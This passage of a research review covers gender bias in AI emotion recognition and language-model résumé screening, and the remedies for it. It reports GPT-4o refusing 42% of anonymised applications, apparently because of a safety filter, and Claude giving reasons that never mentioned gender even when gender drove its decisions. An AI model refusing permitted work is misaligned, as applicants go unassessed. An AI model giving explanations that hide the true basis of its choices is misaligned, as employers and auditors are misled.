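Any score above zero counted as pain. Trained coders can agree on these movements more easily than on an emotion, so annotators' stereotypes are less likely to affect the labels. But raised cheeks are also part of a smile, so a smiling patient may count as being in pain, while a patient with a painful shoulder who keeps a straight face counts as pain-free. If men hide pain more than women do, the formula misses more of men's pain before any model is trained, and the table understates the gap. The patients' own ratings would catch some of these cases, though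 Green and colleagues note that social norms also influence how women and men report pain.

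## Do they read women's and men's voices and words equally well?

Software that analyses voices and words has gender gaps too, but they don't all favour the same gender. With voices, it reads women better in some cases and men better in others, depending on the emotion and the collection of recordings. In writing, classifiers miss more of men's emotions than of women's. Language models given a person's gender tend to attribute anger to men and sadness to women.

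These gaps probably matter more to job applicants than the gaps in reading faces, because HireVue and the interview tool that Avery and colleagues tested analyse language, not faces. But like the studies of faces, the studies below did not test any product that scores interviews.

### How a voice becomes an emotion

A typical speech emotion recogniser cuts a recording into 25-millisecond slices, with a new slice starting every 10 milliseconds. In the recogniser Zhou and colleagues built for *Emotional Voice Conversion* (2021), software turned each slice into 312 numbers describing features such as how the sound's energy is spread across frequencies. A neural network then processed the slices in order and gave a probability for each emotion. Newer recognisers often take their numbers from a speech model already trained on large amounts of unlabelled audio, so developers only need to train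 a small classifier that uses them.

Pitch carries both emotion and gender. Zhou and colleagues recorded ten English speakers and ten Mandarin speakers, half of them women, reading the same sentences in different emotional tones. This was their average pitch in hertz:

| Speakers | Neutral | Sad | Angry | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, women | 149 | 154 | 167 | 207 |
| English, men | 108 | 115 | 135 | 143 |
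| Mandarin, women | 157 | 200 | 193 | 221 |
| Mandarin, men | 91 | 102 | 144 | 142 |

The English-speaking women's neutral voices were higher-pitched than the men's happy ones. A recogniser that treats high pitch as a sign of happiness, without allowing for the speaker's usual pitch, would misclassify neutral women as happy. Allowing for usual pitch may not be enough, because the Mandarin-speaking men's voices were much lower when sad than when angry, while the women's were slightly higher when sad. A rule learned from the men would fail on the women. With only five speakers per group, one person's habits could explain some of this.

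Removing pitch from a recording would not remove cues to the speaker's gender. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined how speech translation models choose between masculine and feminine words for a speaker. The frequencies that most influenced the choice were outside the pitch range and roughly matched the resonances of the throat and mouth, which differ between women and men but also distinguish vowels. A developer can delete "she" from a text, but a voice carries words, identity and emotion in the same signal, and removing one often damages the others, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues point out in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). They also cite evidence that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's, which could disadvantage women in phone interviews before any recogniser is involved.

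### Ninety-six recognisers

The largest early comparison is by Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Emo-bias*. They combined 15 pretrained speech models and one older set of audio features with six collections of recordings, four in English and two in Mandarin, and trained 96 recognisers. For each emotion they compared women's and men's F1 scores. F1 is a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms:

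F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Overall scores were slightly higher for women, by 2.5 points on CREMA-D and 1.7 on IEMOCAP, two collections of English recordings by actors. The gaps for single emotions were much larger. On Mandarin podcasts, the recognisers scored about 29 points higher for happy women than for happy men, and about 25 points higher for neutral men than for neutral women. On English podcasts, the largest gap in women's favour was about 9 points, for anger.

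The pattern varied little between pretrained models but a great deal between collections, so Lin and colleagues checked whether the gaps correlated with the mix of emotions in the training recordings. In the acted collections they often did, with correlations between 0.35 and 1.00, while in the podcasts the correlations were weaker, between 0.22 and 0.62. All the pretrained models placed women's voices closer than men's to positive-sounding speech, but the strength of this association barely predicted a recogniser's gender gap.

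These correlations are weaker evidence against the training recordings than they appear. One of the acted collections has only four emotions, so its correlation of 1.00 is based on four points. F1 also depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a recogniser detects 70% of happy speakers and wrongly calls 10% of the others happy, regardless of gender. If 40% of the women's recordings and 20% of the men's are happy, its F1 score will be 76 for women and 67 for men. If the test recordings have the same imbalance as the training recordings, some of the gap comes from how F1 is calculated, not from a difference in how the recogniser handles women's and men's voices.

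Ogunnubi and colleagues avoid F1. They trained recognisers based on two pretrained models, HuBERT and WavLM, on CREMA-D, where each emotion is about equally common, and then used their second model to estimate how much a speaker's sex contributes to the error for each emotion. HuBERT was right about two-thirds of the time and WavLM 62% of the time. The weights have no natural unit, so they are best compared with one another:

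| Emotion | Weight on sex, HuBERT | Weight on sex, WavLM | Larger error for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 0.140 | 0.180 | Men |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | Men |
| Angry | 0.004 | 0.025 | Women |
| Disgust | 0.027 | 0.023 | Women |
| Neutral | 0.057 | 0.058 | Women |
| Sad | 0.068 | 0.073 | Women |

Emotion recognition is less accurate for women on more of the emotions, but the biggest gap by far is for happiness, where it is less accurate for men. The researchers suggest that the larger number of male recordings may explain the errors for women, but that can't explain the errors for happy men.

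Both studies used CREMA-D, and both found happiness harder to recognise in men. They seem to disagree about sadness, for which Lin and colleagues' recognisers scored about 8 points higher for women. Both results could be right, because Ogunnubi and colleagues measure the error on "sad" across all recordings, including those of people who aren't sad. A recogniser that readily labels women as sad would detect more of the sad women but also mislabel more of the others.

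### Other recordings, other labellers

Results for voices are hard to generalise even when the software stays the same. *EMOVOME* (2024) tested recognisers on Spanish voice messages. When experts had labelled the messages, the recognisers were about 10 points more accurate for men at judging how positive and how intense the emotion was. When the labels combined expert and non-expert judgements, the gaps were 1.4 points or less. On RAVDESS, a collection of short clips by English-speaking actors, emotion recognition was about 30 points better for women. On IEMOCAP it was about 6 points better for men, although Lin and colleagues found a small advantage for women on the same collection.

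Whether a recogniser reads women's or men's voices better can also depend on the method used to adapt it to another language. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) adapted recognisers trained on English podcasts to Mandarin ones. With one method, the score for anger in Mandarin was 70% for women and 58% for men. With another, it was 48% for women and 64% for men. Adjusting a recogniser to treat women and men more equally in English also left a larger gap in Mandarin than in English. A vendor that tests its product for fairness in one language therefore cannot assume the result holds in another.

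### Language models that listen

Speech language models take audio as well as text, so an employer could ask one how an applicant sounds without first training a model. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on television dialogue in English, Japanese and German. The dataset has about 29,000 lines, each labelled with one of seven emotions, and the researchers identified each speaker's gender from the video, the voice and cast information. They used 3,000 lines for testing, split almost evenly between women and men.

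Each model processed the audio of the lines twice, once without a transcript and once with a correct one. The gap in the table is the average difference between women and men across true-positive rate, false-positive rate, F1 and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, speech only | Accuracy, with transcript | Gap, speech only | Gap, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.3% | 30.8% | 5.5 points | 4.4 points |
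| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 44.5% | 55.0% | 5.6 points | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 44.6% | 51.8% | 4.4 points | 5.0 points |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 40.0% | 42.6% | 5.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Ultravox-0.4 | 25.3% | 30.8% | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2-Audio, ordinary training | 46.1% | 54.8% | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |
| Qwen2-Audio, new objective | 54.3% | 58.7% | 4.3 points | 3.5 points |

Adding the transcript made four of the five untrained models more accurate, but it narrowed the gender gap in only two of those four. Ultravox had the smallest gap when given only speech, but it was also wrong three-quarters of the time, which leaves little room for a gap.

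The models generally did best in English and worst in Japanese. For GPT-4o mini audio, adding the transcript narrowed the gap in English from 6.0 to 4.2 points but widened it in German from 3.7 to 6.0 and in Japanese from 2.6 to 4.3.

These gaps are absolute values, so they don't show whether a model performed worse for women or for men, and they can't cancel out. By a rough calculation, with around 500 lines per gender in each language, an unbiased model would still show an accuracy gap of about 2.5 points by chance. Many of the accuracy gaps for single languages are no larger than that.

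The last row of the table shows the effect of the training method that Pang and colleagues propose. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Their objective adds a penalty for the gender gap:

total = average error + λ × (largest gap between women's and men's average error in any one language)²

Taking the largest gap, and not the average, stops small gaps in two languages from hiding a big one in the third. Squaring it makes large gaps especially costly. The weight λ starts at zero, so the model first learns the task, and then changes after each check on a separate set of recordings:

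new λ = old λ + 0.5 × (measured gap − 0.02), kept between 0 and 10

The new objective is best compared with ordinary training of the same model, because the other models weren't trained on this dialogue. With speech alone, the new objective raised accuracy by 8 points and narrowed the gap between women and men by 0.6 points. With transcripts, it raised accuracy by 4 points and left the gap about the same. It therefore improved accuracy more than fairness, even though it includes a fairness penalty. In German without transcripts, the trained model's accuracy still differed between women and men by 9.2 points, more than any untrained model's. The researchers report only one random seed, so another training run might give different results. Fixing λ at 10 reduced the speech-only gap to 2.5 points, but accuracy fell to 29%.

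*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (Licht, 2025) reports the direction of models' errors for women and men. Five Gemini and Qwen models rated how intensely speakers expressed emotion in videos with sound, and Licht averaged the difference between each model's ratings and those of human raters. On clips by actors, all five models underestimated the intensity, and four underestimated men's by 1 to 8 points more than women's on a 100-point scale. On speeches from the Canadian House of Commons, four models rated women 2 to 3 points higher than men relative to the human ratings, and one rated men 4 points higher.

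The smaller of these gaps may be due to chance. Licht's significance tests treat 120 random resamples of the same videos as new evidence, which makes almost any difference look certain. The human ratings may also be biased. Raters scored the female actors 5.5 points higher than the male actors, either because the women acted more intensely or because the raters were biased, in which case most of the models added to that bias. In the parliamentary speeches, the models measured intensity poorly for everyone, and their scores had a correlation of at most 0.46 with the human ratings.

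### What men write

The evidence on writing is much more consistent. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million posts by about 147,000 people on TalkLife, a social media platform for sharing emotional experiences. Users tag each post with their own mood, so the labels are self-reported rather than guessed by strangers. The study used 16 of these moods, such as "lonely", "furious" and "excited", and each user's self-reported gender.

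They ran the posts through five kinds of trained classifier, three dictionary methods that count emotional words, and nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They counted how often the software called a negative post positive, or the reverse, and how often it called an emotional post neutral.

The researchers registered their analysis plan for the trained classifiers and dictionaries in advance. These tools made the first kind of error significantly more often for men in all 18 comparisons of positive or negative posts, 43 of 45 comparisons of broader emotions and 115 of 144 comparisons of single moods. No comparison showed a significantly higher error rate for women. The language models, which were not part of the registered plan, also made more errors about men.

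To show what this could do to later analyses, Smirnov and colleagues calculate how much more emotion the software would find in women's posts than in men's if both groups felt the same. If it misses a share *e* of women's emotional posts and a share *e* + Δ of men's, the apparent excess is

(1 − e) ÷ (1 − e − Δ) − 1

With 40% missed for women and 46% for men, the software finds 60% of women's emotional posts and 54% of men's, so women appear 11% more emotional. In 48% of the combinations of model and mood, the excess was above 10%, and the highest was about 50%. These are the averages for some of the moods:

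| Mood the author chose | Apparent excess among women |
|---|---|
| Excited | 24% |
| Furious | 17% |
| Lonely | 16% |
| Happy | 10% |
| Sad | 9% |
| Angry | 5% |
| Annoyed | 4% |

The researchers compare these figures with changes after real events, such as a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a Spanish prime minister. But the formula compares an all-female group with an all-male one. In the example above, if the share of women among the writers rose from 50% to 60%, detected emotion would rise by only about 1%. The bias is therefore a serious problem when comparing women with men, but a much smaller one when tracking a mixed population over time.

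It is still unclear why the software misses more of men's emotions. Human readers also misjudge men more often. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, annotators guessed the author's emotion wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. Classifiers may therefore have learned the gap from human labels. But the gap also appears with dictionary methods, which count words instead of learning from labelled posts. This suggests that men's posts may contain fewer clues, in which case better labels would help only a little.

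None of this software received the writer's gender, so it treats men and women identically, but it fails the standard of equal error rates. An employer who used it to score enthusiasm in written answers would probably underrate men, because "excited" has the largest gap. This is an extrapolation from TalkLife posts, and people write differently to an employer.

### When the text says who feels it

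A text can also reveal the gender of the person it describes, whoever wrote it. For example, a reference letter might say "she", or a recruiter might type an applicant's name into a chatbot. The risk is that a model guesses the person's emotion from a gender stereotype.

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, gave five language models 7,586 real events that people had described in a survey, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. They told each model to answer as a man or as a woman and to name the main emotion it would feel. These are the totals for all five models:

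| Emotion | Answering as a man | Answering as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The difference varied by model. Llama2-70b chose anger 3,270 times when answering as a man and 645 times when answering as a woman, while Mistral-7b and GPT-4 were less skewed.

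The survey can be used to test whether the models have merely learned how women and men really react, because each person had said which emotion the event caused. When Llama2-13b answered as a woman, it recognised only 49% of the events that had caused anger, compared with 93% when it answered as a man. As a woman it recognised 98% of the sad events, but more than half of the events it called sad had caused a different emotion. This is good evidence that the model misjudges particular events, but it doesn't show how often women and men get angry in daily life, because participants were all asked for an example of each emotion.

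Those models are now old, but *From Anger to Joy* (2025), which gave models a nationality as well as a gender, again found that they linked anger with men and sadness and fear with women. They assigned joy about equally to both. Models may also stereotype more when playing a role than when judging somebody else.

Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, took 1,000 captions that describe a person in a photograph and what is happening around them, and made a gender-swapped version of each. Six models then picked the person's likely emotions from a list of 26. Only four of 155 tests were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about eight, so the results hardly support the researchers' conclusion that most models are biased. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLLaMA had no significant results.

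The study doesn't show that the models are fair, either. It compares only each emotion's total in the women's and men's captions, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers could check for this with the answers they already have by counting the pairs in which the answers differ, as paired audits of résumé screeners do.

Herbert and colleagues also trained one copy of a Mistral model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 about men, then gave both the same 1,000 captions with the gender removed. The copy trained on captions about women chose "suffering" 79 times and "fear" 23 times, while the other chose "suffering" 20 times and "fear" 59 times. A small amount of one-sided training can therefore change a model's answers, but the two training sets also described different scenes, so gender may not be the cause of the difference.

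### Why neither gender always does worse

The studies that report separate results for happiness, anger and sadness compare like this:

| Study | What the software judges | Happiness | Anger | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, on CREMA-D | Voice | Better for women | About equal | Better for women |
| Ogunnubi and colleagues | Voice | Better for women | Slightly better for men | Better for men |
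| Smirnov and colleagues | The author's words | Better for women | Slightly better for women | Better for women |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | An imagined person | Expected more of women | Expected more of men | Expected more of women |

Part of the reason is that these systems must choose one emotion, so if they label women "sad" more often, they must use other labels less often. They will then detect more of women's sadness and miss more of their anger, as Llama2-13b did. This kind of stereotype moves errors from one emotion to another, so it can't make the software worse for women on every emotion. Men's writing is different, perhaps because it gives the software fewer clues to any emotion.

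The gaps also have separate causes. Those for voices depend on who recorded which emotions and who labelled them, while those for people described in text depend on what a model has learned about women and men in general. The two gaps need not favour the same gender, so a tool that combines an applicant's voice with a transcript could add them together or offset one with the other.

Happiness comes closest to a consistent pattern, with recognisers usually identifying it less accurately in men than in women. However, two of the three methods that Upadhyay and colleagues used to adapt recognisers to Mandarin recognised happiness better in men.

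## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

Removing applicants' names from résumés closes the gap that the names cause and has few drawbacks, but other clues to gender remain. Telling a language model to ignore gender does not reliably work. Developers can also edit the model's internal numbers or change how they train it, though some of these methods make the system less accurate. An employer can adjust the final cut-off, but this means holding women and men to different standards.

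### Removing names

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested two remedies in a Japanese setting. They took 60 real résumés from the *JobFair* collection, half from finance and half from healthcare, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite them as rirekisho, the standard Japanese résumé. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 10 for two jobs, such as finance manager and secretary. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's names and 12 men's, always with the surname Sato. The researchers repeated the scoring with an added instruction to be neutral, and again with the names removed and no such instruction.

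With names visible, women scored 0.16 points higher on average. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between paired scores, the preference for women was 0.38 for GPT-4o, 0.34 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant preference. The gap was similar for all four jobs. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, although they hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. Gao and colleagues had found no gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it gave yes-or-no answers about short profiles, so results from one task may not hold for another.

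A privacy filter then replaced every name with a placeholder, and the women's advantage almost disappeared. This was bound to happen because the woman's and the man's applications were now the same text, so the test shows only that the filter caught every name. The scores were also noisy, with the models giving two identical applications different scores in 17% of pairs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

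Removing the names left the general level of scores unchanged. But GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the applications that had a placeholder instead of a name, apparently because the placeholder triggered a safety filter. An employer who did not notice could lose a large share of its applicants. A plainer label such as "Candidate A" might avoid the problem, though Hoffstedde and colleagues did not try one.

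The bigger weakness of removing names is that other details can still reveal gender. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might mention a robotics club and building computers, another baking pastries. The 18 models they tested could guess the intended gender with F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and relied mainly on hobbies and activities. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) removed names and feminine job titles from German résumés written by language models and could still tell which ones had been written for women.

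In the Singapore study, the models favoured the hobbies and activities of Chinese and white men, whereas most audits that change names find a preference for women. The gender differences were smaller than the ethnic ones. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical markers, and a recruiter might consider a robotics club more relevant to some jobs than baking. Still, if models mark down women's hobbies, hiding only the names could leave women worse off.

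An employer could delete the hobbies too, which would remove some of the proxies for gender but also hide volunteering or club leadership that might be relevant to the job. Deleting words that state gender outright loses less useful information. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this to online biographies, their classifiers stayed about as accurate.

### Asking the model to be neutral

An employer who uses a model through a vendor can usually change only the prompt. Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap favouring women fell from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change that chance could easily explain. The margin of error ranges from a reduction of about 40% to a slight increase. They tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

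Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tried two other prompts in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models: When ChatGPT Becomes a Hiring Manager*. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, and its seven models are old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The researchers took 120 real résumés from 24 fields and gave each one a woman's name, a man's name, or a gender-neutral name followed by "she/her", "he/him" or "they/them". In separate questions, they asked each model to rate the candidate's qualifications from 1 to 10, whether it would hire the candidate, and what total pay it would offer.

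Across all the models, women were 14% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models generally rated them as better qualified. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. Averaged across all fields, the difference was under 3 cents on the dollar. In the worst case, Mistral offered women in consulting 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Candidates with "they/them" pronouns usually got the highest ratings for qualifications but had no consistent advantage or disadvantage in hiring.

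The first remedy asked the model to give a reason for its answer. The second told it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. Neither reduced bias consistently, alone or combined, and sometimes they made it worse. When pronouns signalled gender, GPT-3.5's hiring decisions did not differ significantly by gender under the plain prompt, but they did with the diversity statement. With one of the two remedies, the middle-sized Llama 2 was three times as likely to hire women as men. The prompt that led to Mistral's offer of 89 cents on the dollar also included the diversity statement.

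Gerszberg and colleagues measure bias as one minus the p-value, the probability of seeing such a difference by chance. This measures how strong the evidence for a gap is, not how large the gap is. A gap with a p-value of 0.01 scores 0.99, and one with a p-value of one in a trillion scores almost exactly 1. A prompt that halved a large gap could therefore appear to have no effect. The study gives stronger evidence that these prompts can create a gap than that they never shrink one.

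Asking for reasons also made the models less likely to hire anyone. Hiring fell by 15% when names indicated gender and by 26% when pronouns did. When the prompt already contained the diversity statement, it fell by 40% with names and 34% with pronouns. Adding this request to make hiring fairer would have changed many more decisions than the candidate's gender did.

### When the prompt becomes realistic

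Earlier studies had found that instructions against bias work well. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suspected this was because the test prompts were simple. They gave models real IT résumés with the names and pronouns changed and asked whether to interview each candidate. They used four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity. They then repeated the test with a description of Meta's locations and culture, taken from its careers page, added to the prompt.

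Averaged over the four instructions, the gap favouring women rose from 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.7 to 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.8 to 6.1 for GPT-4o. The gaps were largest when the models were also asked for a brief explanation and told that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview. In that setting, with the short legal reminder, GPT-4o advanced 34.7% of the women and 21.6% of the men, giving men an impact ratio of 0.62, far below the four-fifths threshold. An audit with a bare prompt would have missed the problem for most of these models.

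It is unclear why a company description has this effect. Meta's text includes language about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the models still favoured women when the researchers deleted that language.

An employer who checks for bias by reading the models' explanations will find reasons that sound fair. The researchers read Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning for 63 résumés where changing the name and pronouns had changed the decision, and none of it mentioned gender or race. In one case, the model accepted a Black woman, praising her leadership and long experience, but rejected a white man with the same résumé because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

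### Editing gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove gender from the lists of numbers that represent each word inside the model. The edit has four steps:

1. Run the model on a separate set of invented decisions about women and men, and average the numbers at each layer for each gender.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction, *u*.
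3. Measure how far each gender's average lies along *u*, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every word to that midpoint, at every layer.

If *v* is the list of numbers for one word, the last step replaces it with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

v · u is the word's position along the gender direction. Suppose texts about men average 2 and texts about women average 6, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves a word at 7 or 1 to 4 and doesn't change its position in directions at right angles to this one. The researchers did the same for race. In early trials, they had set the position to zero instead, but this damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

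The table averages results over the four anti-bias instructions. Gaps are in percentage points and favour women unless marked. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Gap, simple prompt | Gap, company description | Gap after the edit | Candidates advanced, before and after the edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.3 (favouring men) | 6.8 | 2.4 | 39.7%, 32.9% | −0.1 |
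| Gemma-3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 53.5%, 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 83.1%, 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 (favouring men) | 79.6%, 79.3% | −0.5 |

The edit removed about two-thirds of Mistral's gap, which was the only large one. The averages make the result for Gemma-3 12B look better than it was, because after the edit the model favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The gap under the first instruction was larger than before the edit.

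Gemma-3 12B also advanced 13.5 percentage points more candidates after the edit. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But by a rough calculation, raising every group to the rate of the most favoured one would have added only about 6 or 7 points. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, so an employer would have to reset its screening standard.

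Editing a model requires access to its internal numbers. Developers can edit their own models, and anyone can edit an open one, but an employer who uses GPT-4o or Claude through a vendor cannot. It is also uncertain whether editing works when a résumé signals gender only indirectly. It reduced racial gaps when the applicant's college was the only clue to race, but the study did not run that test for gender.

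A model can introduce bias by inventing evidence, as an example from *Acmite* (2026), a newer method, shows. In the prompt, a woman and a man tie at every stage of an interview, and the model continues the story. The unmodified model made up a final round in which the woman was creative and the man analytical, and the woman was hired. With the method applied, the model still added a final round but attached no skills to either gender. A single example is weak evidence of how often the method works.

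### Changing the training

Research on training methods is further along for emotion recognition, where every recording has a label. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods on podcasts and on CREMA-D, the collection of clips by actors. They unbalanced the training recordings to make the problem harder. For podcasts, they used 7,142 recordings of happy men and 357 of happy women, but 2,051 of sad women and 102 of sad men. The test recordings kept their natural mix.

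When the training data had about 20 recordings of one gender for each recording of the other, the gap in true-positive rates between genders was 19 points on podcasts, compared with 8 points when the data was balanced. Among actors, the gap was 28 points instead of 10. These figures combine the gaps for all emotions, regardless of which gender each gap favored.

The main methods work as follows. Reweighting makes each recording from the rarer gender count for more during training. Downsampling throws away recordings until women and men are equally common for every emotion. Worst-group optimisation minimises the error of whichever gender currently has the higher error, instead of the average error. An adjusted version guards against memorising the few examples of a small group by minimising

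the largest value, over the groups, of (the group's average error + λ ÷ √n)

where *n* is the number of recordings in the group and λ sets the strength of the adjustment.

Adversarial training uses two networks with opposing goals. One learns to predict the speaker's gender from the internal numbers of the other, the emotion recogniser. The recogniser learns to identify the emotion while making those predictions fail. If it succeeds, its numbers no longer reveal gender.

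The table shows results for recognisers based on WavLM. F1 is averaged over emotions, and the parity gap measures how unequally the recogniser assigns labels to women and men.

| Method | Podcasts: F1 | Podcasts: true-positive gap | Podcasts: parity gap | Actors: F1 | Actors: true-positive gap | Actors: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 19 | 12 | 65 | 28 | 10 |
| Reweighting | 37 | 8 | 8 | 65 | 17 | 6 |
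| Downsampling | 35 | 9 | 9 | 60 | 9 | 3 |
| Worst-group | 42 | 19 | 13 | 63 | 20 | 9 |
| Worst-group, adjusted | 42 | 16 | 11 | 62 | 19 | 8 |
| Adversarial | 39 | 52 | 3 | 64 | 64 | 4 |

Reweighting comes out best among these. Lin and colleagues call its F1 comparable to that of ordinary training, which holds for the actors but not for podcasts, where F1 fell from 43 to 37. Ordinary training with balanced recordings reached 41 on podcasts, so collecting more recordings from underrepresented speakers would probably be better than reweighting the few available, where a developer can afford it.

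As intended, adversarial training led the recogniser to give both genders each label about equally often, but it made the recogniser less fair by most measures. The gap in true-positive rates more than doubled. The gap in F1 on podcasts rose from 13 points to 48, so the recogniser must have worked far better for one gender than for the other on some emotions. Lin and colleagues suggest that removing gender information also destroyed information about emotions that occur together.

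The methods above all require data on each speaker's gender. Five of the 13 methods tested do not, but on podcasts the best of those five still left an 18-point gender gap in true-positive rate, only slightly smaller than the gap with no mitigation.

*CO-VADA* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers another method that needs no gender labels. Developers first train a recogniser just long enough to pick up the most obvious patterns. Within each emotion, they then separate the recordings that are easy for it to classify from those that are hard. If most of the happy speakers are women, the easy happy recordings will mostly be women's. Voice-conversion software puts the words and emotion of an easy recording into the voice of a speaker from a hard one, which in this example produces happy speech in men's voices. The developers add the converted recordings to the originals and train a new recogniser.

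On the unbalanced CREMA-D recordings, this method narrowed the true-positive gap from 27.8 to 23.3 points with no loss of F1. Most of the benefit came from the voice conversion, since pairing recordings at random reduced the gap to 24.0. The method helped least with happiness, which had the largest gap. The gap fell only from 37.9 to 37.4 points for happiness, compared with a fall from 27.9 to 22.9 for fear. Pitch carries both gender and emotion, so changing the voice may blur the emotion the recogniser is supposed to learn. In *EMO-Debias*, reweighting cut the gap on the same unbalanced collection to 17 points, so voice conversion is mainly useful when the recordings have no gender labels.

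### Changing the decision

Developers can also build a fairness standard into the decision rule. Under a fairness constraint, training looks for the most accurate model whose gender gap stays below a chosen limit. A softer version adds a penalty for the gap. One of the 13 methods in *EMO-Debias* uses such a penalty, and it narrowed the true-positive gap by only 1 or 2 points. A stronger penalty can ruin the system, as it did when Pang and colleagues fixed theirs at its highest setting.

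A constrained screener applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't need an applicant's gender as an input. But it may meet the limit by using proxies for gender. If women's selection rate is too low and their résumés include the word "volunteered" more often than men's, the model can raise the rate by giving credit for that word. This also helps men who use the word, but it doesn't help women who leave it out.

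The other option is to leave the model unchanged and use different cut-offs, for example 77 for women and 80 for men. This works with any screener that gives a score, and it makes the size of the adjustment clear. But the employer must know each applicant's gender, and the practice may be illegal.

Either technique can equalise selection rates or error rates, but usually not both. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job that 60 of the women and 40 of the men could do well. A screener that makes no mistakes advances those 60 women and 40 men. To equalise the selection rates by advancing 50 of each, the employer must reject 10 able women and advance 10 men who can't do the job well. The employer then rejects 17% of the able women but none of the able men, and advances 17% of the men who can't do the job well but none of the women who can't.

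The same holds for imperfect screeners. Let *p* be the share of a group that is able, *t* the share of able applicants the screener advances, and *f* the share of unable applicants it advances. The group's selection rate is

p × t + (1 − p) × f

If the error rates are equal, *t* and *f* are the same for both genders, and the difference between their selection rates is

(women's p − men's p) × (t − f)

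This is zero only if women and men are equally likely to be able to do the job, or if the screener does no better than picking at random. Better software cannot change that, so an employer whose female and male applicants differ in this way has to decide which standard matters more.

The case for different cut-offs is strongest when the score itself is biased. Suppose a screener takes three points off for a career break that doesn't affect how well someone works. A woman who scores 77 after a break is then as good as a man who scores 80 without one, but a single cut-off of 80 rejects her. Defenders of a lower cut-off for women can argue that, unlike a single cut-off, it treats equally able people equally.

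Opponents can reply that the adjustment is poorly targeted, because it gives three points to women who never took a career break and nothing to men who did. The employer also seldom knows how large the adjustment should be. If the average woman's score is only one point too low, adding three points favours women by two. And a man who is rejected with 79 while a woman gets an interview with 78 has a complaint that group averages don't resolve. In this example, the better remedy is to stop marking down career breaks.

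The two sides disagree partly about whether women do the job better than men with the same score. An employer could find out by interviewing a random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and tracking how well those it hires do the job. Without such evidence, the employer would be guessing that a lower cut-off is justified.

Most of the language models tested in recent audits favour women slightly, so an employer who used separate cut-offs to equalise selection rates would often have to set a higher cut-off for women. Anyone who would lower the cut-off for women but never raise it is aiming for something other than equal selection rates, such as making up for disadvantages elsewhere, and needs to defend that aim directly. Where the gap comes from the applicant's name, hiding the name is simpler and applies the same standard to everyone.

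## What does the law require?

US law forbids employers to reject people because of their sex, whether a recruiter or a program makes the decision. But no federal statute requires testing a screening program for gender bias before it is used. New York City does require a test, though few employers have published their results. The European Union has banned most emotion recognition at work since February 2025, but its requirements for hiring software will not apply until December 2027. Where these rules involve measurement, it is mostly used to detect large gaps in selection rates, but most of the gaps found in recent audits of language models are small.

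### Treatment and impact

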